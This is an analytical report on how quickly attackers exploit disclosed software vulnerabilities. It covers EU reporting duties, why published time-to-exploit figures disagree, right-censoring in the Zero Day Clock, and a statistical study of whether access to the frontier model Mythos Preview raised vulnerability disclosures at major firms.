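The reports are not public. They go to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but it can delay doing so on security grounds. In exceptional cases, ENISA receives only part of the information at first.

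Some information will become public. ENISA adds flaws to the European Vulnerability Database once they are fixed, and national teams can warn the public about a particular flaw if necessary. ENISA also prepares a trends report every two years, the first due by September 2028, but it doesn't commit in its FAQ to publishing it. None of these sources gives outsiders a monthly count of exploited vulnerabilities.

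Even officials who can read the reports will lack some of the most useful facts. The form for exploited vulnerabilities records when the manufacturer filed each report and when a fix became available, but it has no field for the date of the first attack. The form for security incidents does have a field for when the incident occurred. The final report must name the attacker if the manufacturer knows who it was. There is no field for whether the attacker used AI, although a manufacturer could mention it in the description of the exploit.

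*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI will make the duty itself unworkable. The law assumes that exploitation is a rare, distinct event that someone can detect. If AI agents constantly attack every exposed product, the paper argues, evidence of exploitation will either be everywhere or, because these attacks leave fainter traces, be absent.

The first half of this argument doesn't fit the evidence so far. VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited CVEs in six months, so exploitation is far from universal, and constant probing wouldn't meet the EU's definition of exploitation unless an attack succeeded. The worry that attacks will leave fainter traces is more serious, because manufacturers have to report only the exploitation they know about. Mayoral-Vilches proposes AI security agents as the remedy and works for a firm that develops them, so the more sweeping predictions deserve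 some caution.

The duty may affect public counts well before the first trend report. A manufacturer that has to tell the authorities about an attack within 24 hours has less to gain from leaving it out of its own advisory. If more advisories mention exploitation, VulnCheck's catalogue will grow faster from September 2026, even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

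## How time-to-exploit is calculated, and why published figures disagree

Claims that attackers are getting faster usually rest on time-to-exploit, the interval between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its exploitation. Seven publishers' headline figures for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days. Much of this spread comes from publishers defining time-to-exploit differently.

The formula is a single subtraction:

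*time-to-exploit = exploit date − disclosure date*

A negative time-to-exploit means the exploit date came before the disclosure date. The disclosure date can be the day a patch came out, the day someone first described the flaw publicly, or the day the CVE record appeared. The exploit date can be the day exploit code appeared, the day of the first attack, the day an attack was first publicly reported, or the day the flaw was added to a KEV catalogue.

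Suppose a vendor announces and patches a flaw on 1 March. Exploit code comes out on 5 March, the first attack happens on 8 March, and the CVE record appears on 10 March. A security firm reports the attack on 20 March, and CISA lists the flaw on 2 April. The table gives the time-to-exploit in days for each pair of dates.

| | Exploit code | First attack | First public report | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
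| From the announcement and patch | 4 | 7 | 19 | 32 |
| From the CVE record | −5 | −2 | 10 | 23 |

Anyone who counts from the CVE record to the first attack will call this flaw a zero-day, even though a patch had been available to customers for a week.

Public data rarely include the date of the first attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) gathered the available dates for 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities from open sources. About 64% of the exploitation dates were the days a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 23% were first-hand observations, nearly all from Shadowserver's decoys. More than a quarter fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch, such as the 287 flaws that CISA listed on its catalogue's first day. Open data had a patch date for only 15.7% of the flaws, so nobody could calculate the interval from patch to exploitation for the rest.

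Errors in the dates can also make exploitation look faster than it was. In a first version of the dataset, 40% of the exploitation dates were the dates when exploit code was published, because one collection tool had recorded them wrongly. One catalogue had used the flaw's publication time for 11% of its listing dates, which would have given each of those flaws a time-to-exploit of zero. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found and corrected both errors because they had recorded the source of every date.

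### The main figures side by side

The lowest figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began an average of seven days before a patch was released. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

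Three other publishers measure the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA. Rapid7 (2026) found that this interval was shrinking, while *The KEV gap* (Kjoelen, 2026) and the network security firm Aviatrix (2026) found that it was growing. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* uses VulnDB, a commercial database that records disclosure dates separately from CVE dates. The Zero Day Clock, created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, reports the steepest fall in time-to-exploit.

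| Publisher | Interval | Flaws in each group | Statistic | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Patch to exploitation | Flaws Google tracked that year | Mean | −1 (2024), −7 (2025) |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | First evidence appeared in the period | Median | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication to CISA listing | Newly disclosed, severity 7 to 10 | Median | 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
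| Kjoelen (Barracuda) | CVE publication to CISA listing | Listed that year, published since 2022 | Median | 6 (2023), 9, 12, 14 (2026) |
| Aviatrix | CVE publication to CISA listing | Listed that year, any age | Median | 15 (2023), 35, 30, 44 (2026) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure to first observed exploitation | Not specified beyond the year | Mean | 745 (2020), 44 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication to first exploitation signal | Year in the CVE identifier | Median | 771 (2018), 0 (2025) |

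VulnCheck's and the Zero Day Clock's time-to-exploit figures for 2025 differ by 120 days because they group flaws differently, even though VulnCheck's catalogue supplies 74% of the Clock's exploit dates. VulnCheck's figure covers every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, including flaws from 2015. The Clock's figure covers only flaws with a 2025 identifier, and it leaves out any of these that attackers will first exploit in 2027.

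Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's median time-to-exploit fell from 120 to 80 days, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of CVE publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. The median fell anyway because first evidence of exploitation became more common in the early months after publication. It appeared between the day after publication and day 120 for about 21% of the flaws in 2025, and between the day after publication and day 80 for about 27% in the first half of 2026. This could have happened without attackers becoming quicker. With 45% more CVEs published, a larger share of the flaws they could choose from was new, which lowers the typical age of a newly exploited flaw.

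The CISA figures disagree for a similar reason. Kjoelen counts a flaw as new if its record appeared in 2022 or later. In 2023 the oldest such flaw was less than two years old, but by July 2026 it was four and a half, so the median can rise even if CISA's speed doesn't change. Rapid7 counts only newly disclosed, severe flaws, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025, which leaves out most slow cases. Aviatrix includes flaws of any age. All three intervals end with a decision by CISA, so they measure the agency's speed as well as the attackers'.

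Mandiant's figure is a mean of two very different groups: zero-days, which have negative values, and N-days, which have positive ones. If attackers exploited eight flaws 15 days before the patch and two flaws 25 days after it, the mean would be minus 7 days, though none of the ten had a value near that. If investigators then learned that one of the eight attacks had begun 100 days earlier than they thought, the mean would drop to minus 17. It would also drop if Mandiant investigated fewer N-days. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) explains the figure as meaning that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, but a mean can't show how often that happens.

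Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid this problem by reporting positive and negative intervals separately. The patch came a median of 7.6 days after the first evidence of exploitation in 59 of their cases, and a median of 188 days before it in 307. Most of these exploitation dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, so the 188 days partly reflect slow listing.

### How the Zero Day Clock works

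Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. The Clock starts with every CVE in the NVD whose identifier dates from 2018 or later, and keeps the roughly 1.5% that appear in CISA's or VulnCheck's KEV catalogue. It then subtracts each CVE's NVD publication date from the date of the first exploitation signal. For CVEs published before 2022 that have no usable early date in the catalogues, it uses the date of exploit code from VulnCheck's XDB collection.

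The Clock then cleans the data by dropping exploit dates before 2010, which are database defaults, and intervals below minus 180 days, which it attributes to CVEs assigned long after the event. It groups flaws by the year in their CVE identifier, records same-day cases as zero, and leaves out years before 2018. For each year it publishes the median, a mean that excludes the top and bottom 5% of values, and the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day, which it calls zero-days.

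The minus 180 rule could remove some real attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The Clock would have excluded a flaw used that long before disclosure.

In the table below, the number exploited by publication day is the Clock's percentage multiplied by its count. The last column runs from 1 January of each year to 11 May 2026, the date of the Clock's last published audit.

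| Year of CVE | Exploited CVEs | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Exploited by publication day | Number (approx.) | Longest interval possible (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 52 | 3,052 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 65 | 2,687 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 83 | 2,322 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 151 | 1,956 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 153 | 1,591 |
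| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 212 | 1,226 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 298 | 861 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 261 | 495 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 30 | 130 |

The figures change with the method and the underlying dates. An earlier version of the Zero Day Clock measured the time to the first working exploit and counted the creation of a demonstration on GitHub, while the current version requires a catalogue listing. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported a median of 84 days for 2021, compared with 68 in the table, although both versions contain 3,515 flaws.

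The 2026 row is especially sparse. Mayoral-Vilches reports that it had grown to about 73 CVEs by 1 July, while VulnCheck had evidence of early exploitation for roughly 200 CVEs published in the first half of the year. Some of those 200 have 2025 identifiers and belong in the 2025 row, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Right-censoring

Right-censoring means that events after the last day of observation are missing from the data. It affects every row of the Clock's table, and the newest rows most. If observation ends on 11 May 2026, a CVE published on 1 January 2026 can have a recorded time-to-exploit of at most 130 days, and one published on 1 May at most 10. The 2018 median of 771 days is longer than any time-to-exploit that could have been recorded by then for a flaw published in 2025.

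The effect can be large. Suppose that of every 100 flaws attackers will ever exploit, they first use 30 on the day of publication, 10 a month later and 60 after two years. Once all the attacks have happened, the median time-to-exploit is two years and the zero-day share is 30%. An analyst who looks four months after publication sees only the first 40 flaws, and so finds a median of zero and a zero-day share of 75%, even though attackers' behavior has not changed.

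Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, a page of endorsements and technical notes, describes time-to-exploit as "collapsing exponentially" but also acknowledges that right-censoring biases recent values downward.

Intervals for the early years are too long if CISA's catalogue is the only source for the exploitation date, because the catalogue opened on 3 November 2021. A flaw published on the last day of 2018 then gets an interval of at least 1,038 days, even if attackers used it the next day. For a flaw published at the start of that year, the minimum is 1,402 days. Right-censoring makes recent intervals too short, and the two biases together produce a downward slope.

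The Clock's other sources reduce the bias in the early years. VulnCheck can record an old public report of an attack, and XDB can supply the date of old exploit code. The 2018 median of 771 days is well below 1,038, so at least half of the flaws published that year must have a date from a source other than CISA. But an XDB date marks the appearance of code rather than an attack. XDB supplies about 670 dates, 19% of the total. If they all belong to CVEs from before 2022, as the procedure implies, nearly half of the intervals for 2018 to 2021 end with an XDB date. Code often comes before attacks, so this probably makes the early intervals shorter and the fall less steep.

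The extra dates don't change which flaws are in the table, because every flaw still needs a catalogue listing. A flaw that attackers used for a month in 2018 and dropped before any such catalogue existed is more likely to be missing than one they were still using in 2022, so slow cases are probably over-represented in the early years. Additional sources can't help with the recent years either, because some of the attacks haven't happened yet.

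Right-censoring doesn't seem to explain the whole fall, however. By 11 May 2026, every CVE published in 2023 had been public for at least 862 days, which is longer than the 2018 median. If attackers had exploited the 2023 flaws on the same timeline as those of 2018, at least half of the eventual cases would already have been visible. Missing the other half could at most double the zero-day share, from 19% to 38%, but the Clock reports 42% for 2023. Better detection could account for this small margin, but censoring alone could not. This method gives no useful limit for 2025, because flaws published that December had been public for only about five months.

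### Brian Martin's criticisms

Brian Martin, in *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter*, likes the idea of the project but thinks the chart mainly reflects skewed data. Martin works on VulnDB, which competes with the Clock's sources, and admits this claim about the data is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

One complaint is that the Clock's pages defined time-to-exploit with different start and end points. When Martin looked, the front page measured from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, while another page measured from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. The Clock has since made the wording of the two pages more similar, but its data still mix exploitation with exploit availability because it uses exploit code for older flaws.

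Martin also objects to treating the CVE date as the disclosure date. CVE-1999-0145, for example, covers a flaw in the Sendmail email software that became public in 1983. As with the made-up flaw patched on 1 March, a late record can make an N-day count as a zero-day. VulnCheck's own researcher, Garrity, accepts this point, and told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws first appeared in public advisories, were then attacked, and only afterwards received a CVE (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

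The effect may be large. Martin found 320 zero-days for 2024 in the Clock and 89 in VulnDB, although VulnDB lists more exploited flaws overall than VulnCheck does. Late CVE records are one likely cause. Another is that the Clock counts every same-day case as a zero-day, even when the attack came a few hours after disclosure. Flashpoint, which owns VulnDB, says that N-days made up over 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years, compared with about 55% in the Clock's data for 2022 to 2025.

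Martin's third criticism is that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, so the early rows can't be compared with the later ones. The post wrongly dates the opening of CISA's catalogue to October 2022 instead of November 2021. This error matters little to the argument, because the vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2020 were still published before the catalogue existed.

Flashpoint uses better disclosure dates, and its mean still fell every year, from 745 days in 2020 to 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Inaccurate CVE dates therefore can't be the only reason that published figures are falling. But if Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, its recent means are right-censored too, and censoring distorts a mean more than a median because a mean depends heavily on the slowest cases.

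### The replication on EU data

Mayoral-Vilches repeated the calculation with 1,632 exploited flaws from ENISA's European Vulnerability Database, measuring the time from a flaw's CVE publication to its entry in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median was 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023, and it stayed below 10 days for flaws published later.

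This dataset is barely separate from CISA's catalogue, which contains 1,628 of its 1,632 flaws. Mayoral-Vilches says so plainly, and claims only that the fall still appears when exploitation is dated by a different rule.

The 202-day figure is a poor starting point for measuring the fall. Mayoral-Vilches sets aside flaws published before November 2021, because CISA could add them only later, but most flaws from 2021 are in that group. A flaw published on 1 January 2021 could not have reached the catalogue in under 306 days. Without 2021, the fall is from 24 days to 5. According to Aviatrix, CISA spent 2022 working through old flaws, which may have slowed its handling of new ones.

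The EU figures are also right-censored. They include only flaws that had reached the catalogue by 1 July 2026, so, like the Clock, they omit a 2025 flaw that attackers first use in 2028. Because the two measures share this bias, they would agree whether or not the trend is real. This weakens Mayoral-Vilches's argument that the trend is robust because a cautious measure and an aggressive one both show it.

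### Comparing years fairly

One remedy is to follow every flaw for the same length of time, as VulnCheck's 31-day count does. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of severity and EPSS scores, checks whether each CVE was added to CISA's catalogue within 180 days. In the made-up example with 100 flaws, using a four-month window would give 40 exploited flaws for every year, correctly showing no change.

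The denominator has to be complete as well. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the share of the Clock's flaws exploited within 24 hours rose from 19% to 58%. The 24-hour window is fixed, but the denominator is the number of flaws exploited so far, which is still growing for recent years. Reporting the number of flaws exploited within the window, or dividing that number by all published CVEs, avoids the problem.

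Fixed windows delay results. The 180-day result for flaws published at the end of October 2026 will not be ready until the end of April 2027, and late reports will keep changing it after that. A 31-day window produces a result sooner but leaves out attacks that start after day 31.

Survival analysis can use flaws with different lengths of follow-up. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works through the data one day at a time. If *n* flaws are still under observation and *d* of them have the event that day, the share that gets through the day is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these daily shares together gives the proportion that has not yet had the event:

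*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to day t*

Cyentia, a security research firm, gives an example using the time companies take to fix flaws. Of 1,000 cases, 250 were still open when the data ended. Averaging only the closed cases gives a mean of 70 days. Treating the open cases as if they closed on the day they were last checked raises the mean to 108 days, which is still too low because those cases remained open after that day.

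In the Kaplan–Meier calculation, 10 of the 1,000 cases close on day 0, leaving 99% open. On day 1, 27 of the remaining 990 close, and the proportion still open falls to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. Another 23 cases are still open that day but have no later observations, so they drop out of the calculation without counting as repaired, and 940 cases remain for day 2. After three months, about 36% of the cases are still open. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses the same method to study how long kernel flaws last before they are fixed.

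A survival analysis of time-to-exploit would treat the first known exploitation as the event and keep every unexploited CVE in the calculation until the last day of observation. Only about 1.5% of CVEs are known to have been exploited, so the curve would never come near 50% and there would be no median. An analyst could instead compare the share of CVEs exploited within 30, 90 and 365 days for each year of publication. Mayoral-Vilches also reproduces "survival" curves from the Clock's data, but these include only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so every curve has to end at zero and the curves don't correct for censoring.

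Neither method corrects for slow or improving detection. If firms notice attacks sooner in 2026 than they did in 2022, the calculated interval will shrink no matter how carefully the analyst handles the follow-up.

### Is exploitation getting faster?

The evidence that exploitation sped up between 2018 and 2023 is fairly good, though the size of the change is uncertain. Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. This series doesn't depend on when CISA opened its catalogue. But 70% of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied for 2023 were zero-days, so part of the fall may come from attackers using more zero-days rather than exploiting disclosed flaws faster. Flashpoint attributes the speedup to researchers publishing working exploit code, which attackers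 combine with tools that scan the whole internet for vulnerable machines.

There is much less evidence that exploitation has become even faster since 2024. In VulnCheck's data, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication has stayed at about 200. VulnCheck (2026) described the timing of exploitation in 2025 as "highly consistent with 2024". Its share of flaws exploited by publication day shows no trend, at 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Even in the Clock's table, the number of flaws exploited by publication day fell from about 298 for 2024 to 261 for 2025, although late discoveries may still raise the 2025 figure. However, Google's analysts, whose data run two months later than VulnCheck's, reported faster exploitation of high-risk flaws in 2026.

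The timing of the fall doesn't fit the claim that AI caused all of it, which appears in some coverage, including the Tom's Hardware headline *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. In the Clock's figures, the median had already dropped from 771 days to 5.3 for flaws from 2023, which is more than 99% of the total fall. An early demonstration of a language model exploiting real, known flaws came in April 2024, when an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of 15 when given their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. Mayoral-Vilches, who expects AI to transform attacks, agrees that the fall began before capable agents and doesn't prove that AI caused it. Kutscher likewise writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

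AI may still be shortening the interval, but the Clock's median is a poor way to detect this. It reached zero for flaws from 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and it can fall further only if attackers exploit most of these flaws before publication. Many of the dates are also precise only to the day. If attackers cut the time they needed from twelve hours to twelve minutes, the recorded time-to-exploit would stay the same for most flaws with such dates.

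## What a comparison of firms with and without access found

A count of all disclosures mixes the effect of a new model with everything else that changed in 2026, such as greater interest in finding bugs. Project Glasswing makes it possible to separate these effects, because some firms had access to Claude Mythos Preview and others did not. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared the two groups in the most direct published attempt to isolate AI's effect in vulnerability data. Firms with access disclosed far more flaws than firms without it, but attackers did not obviously exploit more of them. The evidence on disclosure is much stronger than the evidence on exploitation.

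### How the comparison works

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that firms with a new tool go from 100 disclosures a month to 300, while firms without it go from 10 to 15. The second group grew by half without the tool, so the first group might have grown by half anyway, to 150. If so, the tool doubled the first group's disclosures, from 150 to 300. The two groups can differ in size and habits, but the method assumes that they would have grown at the same rate without the tool, and nobody can observe whether that is true.

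The 13 firms with access are the twelve launch partners, from April 2026, and IBM, from May. Mosk compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from all its models since September 2025. A second comparison group contains 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June without naming them, so comparisons with this second group stop in May.

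The data cover 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries from China's national database that have no CVE. About 12% of the CVEs affect a Glasswing firm. Mosk assigns each flaw to the maker of the product, not to the finder's employer. The NVD can list a Chrome flaw under Windows and macOS as well, because Chrome runs on both. Assigning such flaws only to the application's maker removes 3,036 CVEs from Microsoft's total and 2,244 from Apple's.

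### How much disclosures rose

The main estimate uses the six months on either side of the launch, October 2025 to September 2026, and this equation:

*log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error*

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published that month. The firm effect accounts for each firm's usual level, and the month effect for anything that affected all firms at once. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined in months with no disclosures. β is the extra growth at firms with access.

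Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Because β is a difference in logarithms, the percentage increase is found by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of β and subtracting 1. *e*^0.784 is 2.19, so the increase is 119%. At the Glasswing firms' earlier average of 29 disclosures a month, that means about 36 more per firm. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.38 to 1.19, so the increase could be as low as 46% or as high as 229%.

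This estimate gives CrowdStrike, which publishes almost nothing, the same weight as Microsoft. The firms' individual averages, also from Mosk, show how uneven the growth was.

| Vulnerabilities per month | Jan 2024 to Mar 2026 | Apr to May 2026 | Jun to Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With access from the launch** | | | |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
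| Cisco | 28 | 30 | 75 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| **Large non-Chinese comparison firms** | | | |
| Adobe | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Intel | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| **Chinese firms** | | | |
| Tenda | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| TOTOLINK | 23 | 72 | 41 |
| Huawei | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Google and Microsoft together account for about 70% of the rise in the Glasswing total between the first and last columns. Giving more weight to firms with more disclosures in the regression therefore produces a much larger effect, slightly more than a tripling. But the main estimate doesn't depend on either company, since leaving out any one of the 13 firms still gives an increase of between 100% and 139%.

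With only 13 Glasswing firms, the usual formula for standard errors can make the result look too certain. Mosk therefore estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested whether the average of the 13 results differed from zero. If access had no effect, an average at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. Eleven of the twelve statistical methods in the study give a confidence interval that excludes zero. A test using a false launch date of April 2025 finds a change of minus 3%, close to the zero expected if nothing happened then.

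High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled, so the additional flaws were not mainly trivial. "High-impact" here means the upper half of all CVEs by the damage they could do, so the category is broad. Memory-safety flaws, which AI finds most easily, rose by 90%, and flaws that can be found only by understanding how the software should behave rose by 105%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the model is better at finding one kind of flaw than the other.

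### How much of the rise is due to Mythos Preview

The Glasswing firms clearly saw a change that the Chinese firms did not. It is harder to attribute all of that change to Mythos Preview, because the estimate varies considerably with the comparison used. The percentages below come from Mosk's coefficients, converted as before.

| Version of the comparison | Coefficient | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
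| Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Chinese firms, more weight to firms with more disclosures | 1.136 | +211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own earlier trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms that the study names | not given | about +90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate step from February 2026 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |

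Chinese firms couldn't use Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or any of Anthropic's public models, while the Glasswing firms could use all of them. The Chinese firms' domestic alternatives were weaker. On ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The 119% is therefore closer to the effect of having the best American models than to the effect of having Mythos Preview alone.

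Mosk tries to separate the two by adding a step from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public. The rise then splits into 57% from February and a further 63% from access to Mythos Preview. This split probably overstates the effect of Opus 4.6, because the February step also covers March, when many partners were already using Mythos Preview. In the version weighted towards large firms, almost all of the rise comes with Mythos Preview.

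March is also hard to interpret because a draft Anthropic blog post became public by accident that month, according to Fortune (2026). The draft warned that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, so anyone who read it had a reason to search their code harder, with or without access. The main estimate counts March as a month before access, but Glasswing disclosures had already started to rise by then, so it probably understates the effect slightly.

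The 26 non-Chinese firms could buy the same public models as the Glasswing firms, which makes them a fairer comparison in that respect. The increase relative to them is only 40%, with a 95% interval from a 5% fall to a 107% rise. The estimate is low partly because this comparison includes only April and May after the launch. The gap with Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months of access, at 27% and 68% above its February level, and was between 62% and 189% above that level in later months.

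Some of the 26 comparison firms also had access to the model, which makes the estimated effect smaller. Oracle writes that its April 2026 updates fix flaws found with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models. On 18 May Cloudflare, another comparison firm, wrote that Anthropic had invited it a few weeks earlier to use the model. At the launch Anthropic had given access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name, so other comparison firms may have had it too.

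Ending the comparison in May avoids a much bigger problem in the later data. In June, Rapid7 announced that it had joined Project Glasswing (Woolwine, 2026). Oracle's disclosures then grew faster than those of any Glasswing firm in the table, and its July update alone listed 1,448 new security patches (Oracle, 2026). Oracle says it had also added monthly security releases to its quarterly ones in May, so the timing of its disclosures changed as well.

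The Chinese comparison has weaknesses unrelated to AI. The version of the regression that gives more weight to firms with more disclosures drops 181 of the 280 firms because it can't include those that published nothing in the whole twelve months. Nearly all of the dropped firms are Chinese, so about 180 of the 267 Chinese firms published nothing. Their counts stay at zero, which makes the group's growth look low. Limiting the group to the 27 named firms largely fixes this, and the increase is still about 90%.

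Mosk found no sign that China's disclosure rules had a different effect after the launch. Chinese vendors issued 62 identifiers a month for their own products after it, up from 46 before. But VulDB, the independent issuer behind many Chinese CVEs, went from 172 identifiers for Chinese products in April to 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months, before the numbers recovered in August. The gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms widened during VulDB's slowdown, so the slowdown could have inflated the estimates, especially those that give more weight to firms with many disclosures.

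Chinese firms may also have gained access to a comparable model before the study ended. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), notes that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If Chinese firms used GLM 5.3 to search their code in August and September, the comparison would understate what a frontier model adds.

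These biases run in both directions. Access to the best models seems to have raised disclosures substantially. Mythos Preview might explain an increase of roughly 40% to 119%, though neither figure is a firm limit.

### Did the firms find more, or publish more?

Mosk found evidence against the possibility that the rise came from firms releasing flaws they already knew about. In that case, many of the new disclosures should have carried identifiers reserved long before. But the median gap between reservation and publication at Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22. Disclosures with a gap of more than 90 days did not increase relative to Chinese firms, while those with a gap of 8 to 90 days rose to about two and a half times their earlier level.

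This rules out a backlog of old reports that already had identifiers, but not a backlog of known internal bugs that had none. A vendor that decided in April to give those bugs identifiers would reserve and publish each one within a few weeks, as it would for a newly discovered bug.

Credits are better evidence that the firms' own searches improved. Flaws credited to internal teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that access produced new information inside the firms. That seems right, although a change in how flaws are numbered could produce the same jump.

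| Who found the flaw | Per firm each month before access | After access | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Someone outside the vendor | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |

Outsiders contributed more of the increase than the internal teams did. This weakens the case that Mythos Preview caused the doubling, because most outsiders didn't have access to it. A few did, such as a Google researcher reporting a flaw in a Microsoft product, but reports from people with no affiliation also tripled, from about 11 per firm each month to 33. Most of the outside increase came from people who weren't credited with any reports in 2024. They were presumably using public models, or at least had more interest in finding bugs than before. Outside reports also rose faster at Glasswing firms than at Chinese ones, so part of the 119% probably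 reflects newcomers choosing well-known American products.

No direct reply to or replication of Mosk's study seems to have appeared by early December, only weeks after its release. The nearest independent check comes from Lbath and colleagues, who used the same public records to compare CVEs that vendors and projects issued for their own software with those issued by third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty companies. In the first ten months of 2026, vendand project CVEs rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for third parties. Before 2026, the vendors' records had grown at most 1.3-fold a year, and since 2022 they had grown more slowly than the third parties'.

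The reversal fits the view that AI helps most when the searcher owns the code. But this check doesn't separate vendors with Mythos Preview from vendors without it, and it would also reflect any change in which vulnerabilities vendors choose to number. Lbath and colleagues also confirm that newcomers have arrived, with 70% of finder credits in 2026 going to people or teams with no earlier credit, up from 51% in 2025.

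VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic is no evidence against Mosk's finding that disclosures doubled at 13 of the largest technology firms. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, or roughly 2,800 over six months, but VulnCheck's count leaves out vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's ledger doesn't cover these either.

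The extra work did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme that records when it tells each vendor about a flaw. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The data cover only flaws that vendors have fixed, and they leave out the partners' large stock of undisclosed discoveries, where a shortage of people to write and test fixes would show up first.

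### Where outside researchers went

Bug bounties pay for a flaw only if nobody has already reported it, so a researcher who hunts for flaws in Apple's code earns less when Apple's own team finds them first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had at least one credit in 2024, and measured how much of each one's work that year was on Glasswing products.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than expected, judging by researchers who had never worked on those products. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' products. Their chance of being credited with any flaw in a given month did not change, so they switched to other products rather than stopped reporting flaws.

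Some of this shift may have begun before the launch, since the same researchers' output on Glasswing products was already gradually declining during 2025. People selected because they were busy with certain products in one year will, on average, do less on those products later, with or without a launch. To limit this effect, Mosk leaves a year between the period used to classify researchers and the launch, but acknowledges that some of the decline may remain.

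The decline was small among the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing products. It came to about one fewer report per person every two years, or roughly 40 fewer a month for the whole group. Over the same period, total outside reports to the 13 firms rose by about 470 a month. The total could rise despite this decline because far more newcomers arrived than established researchers left.

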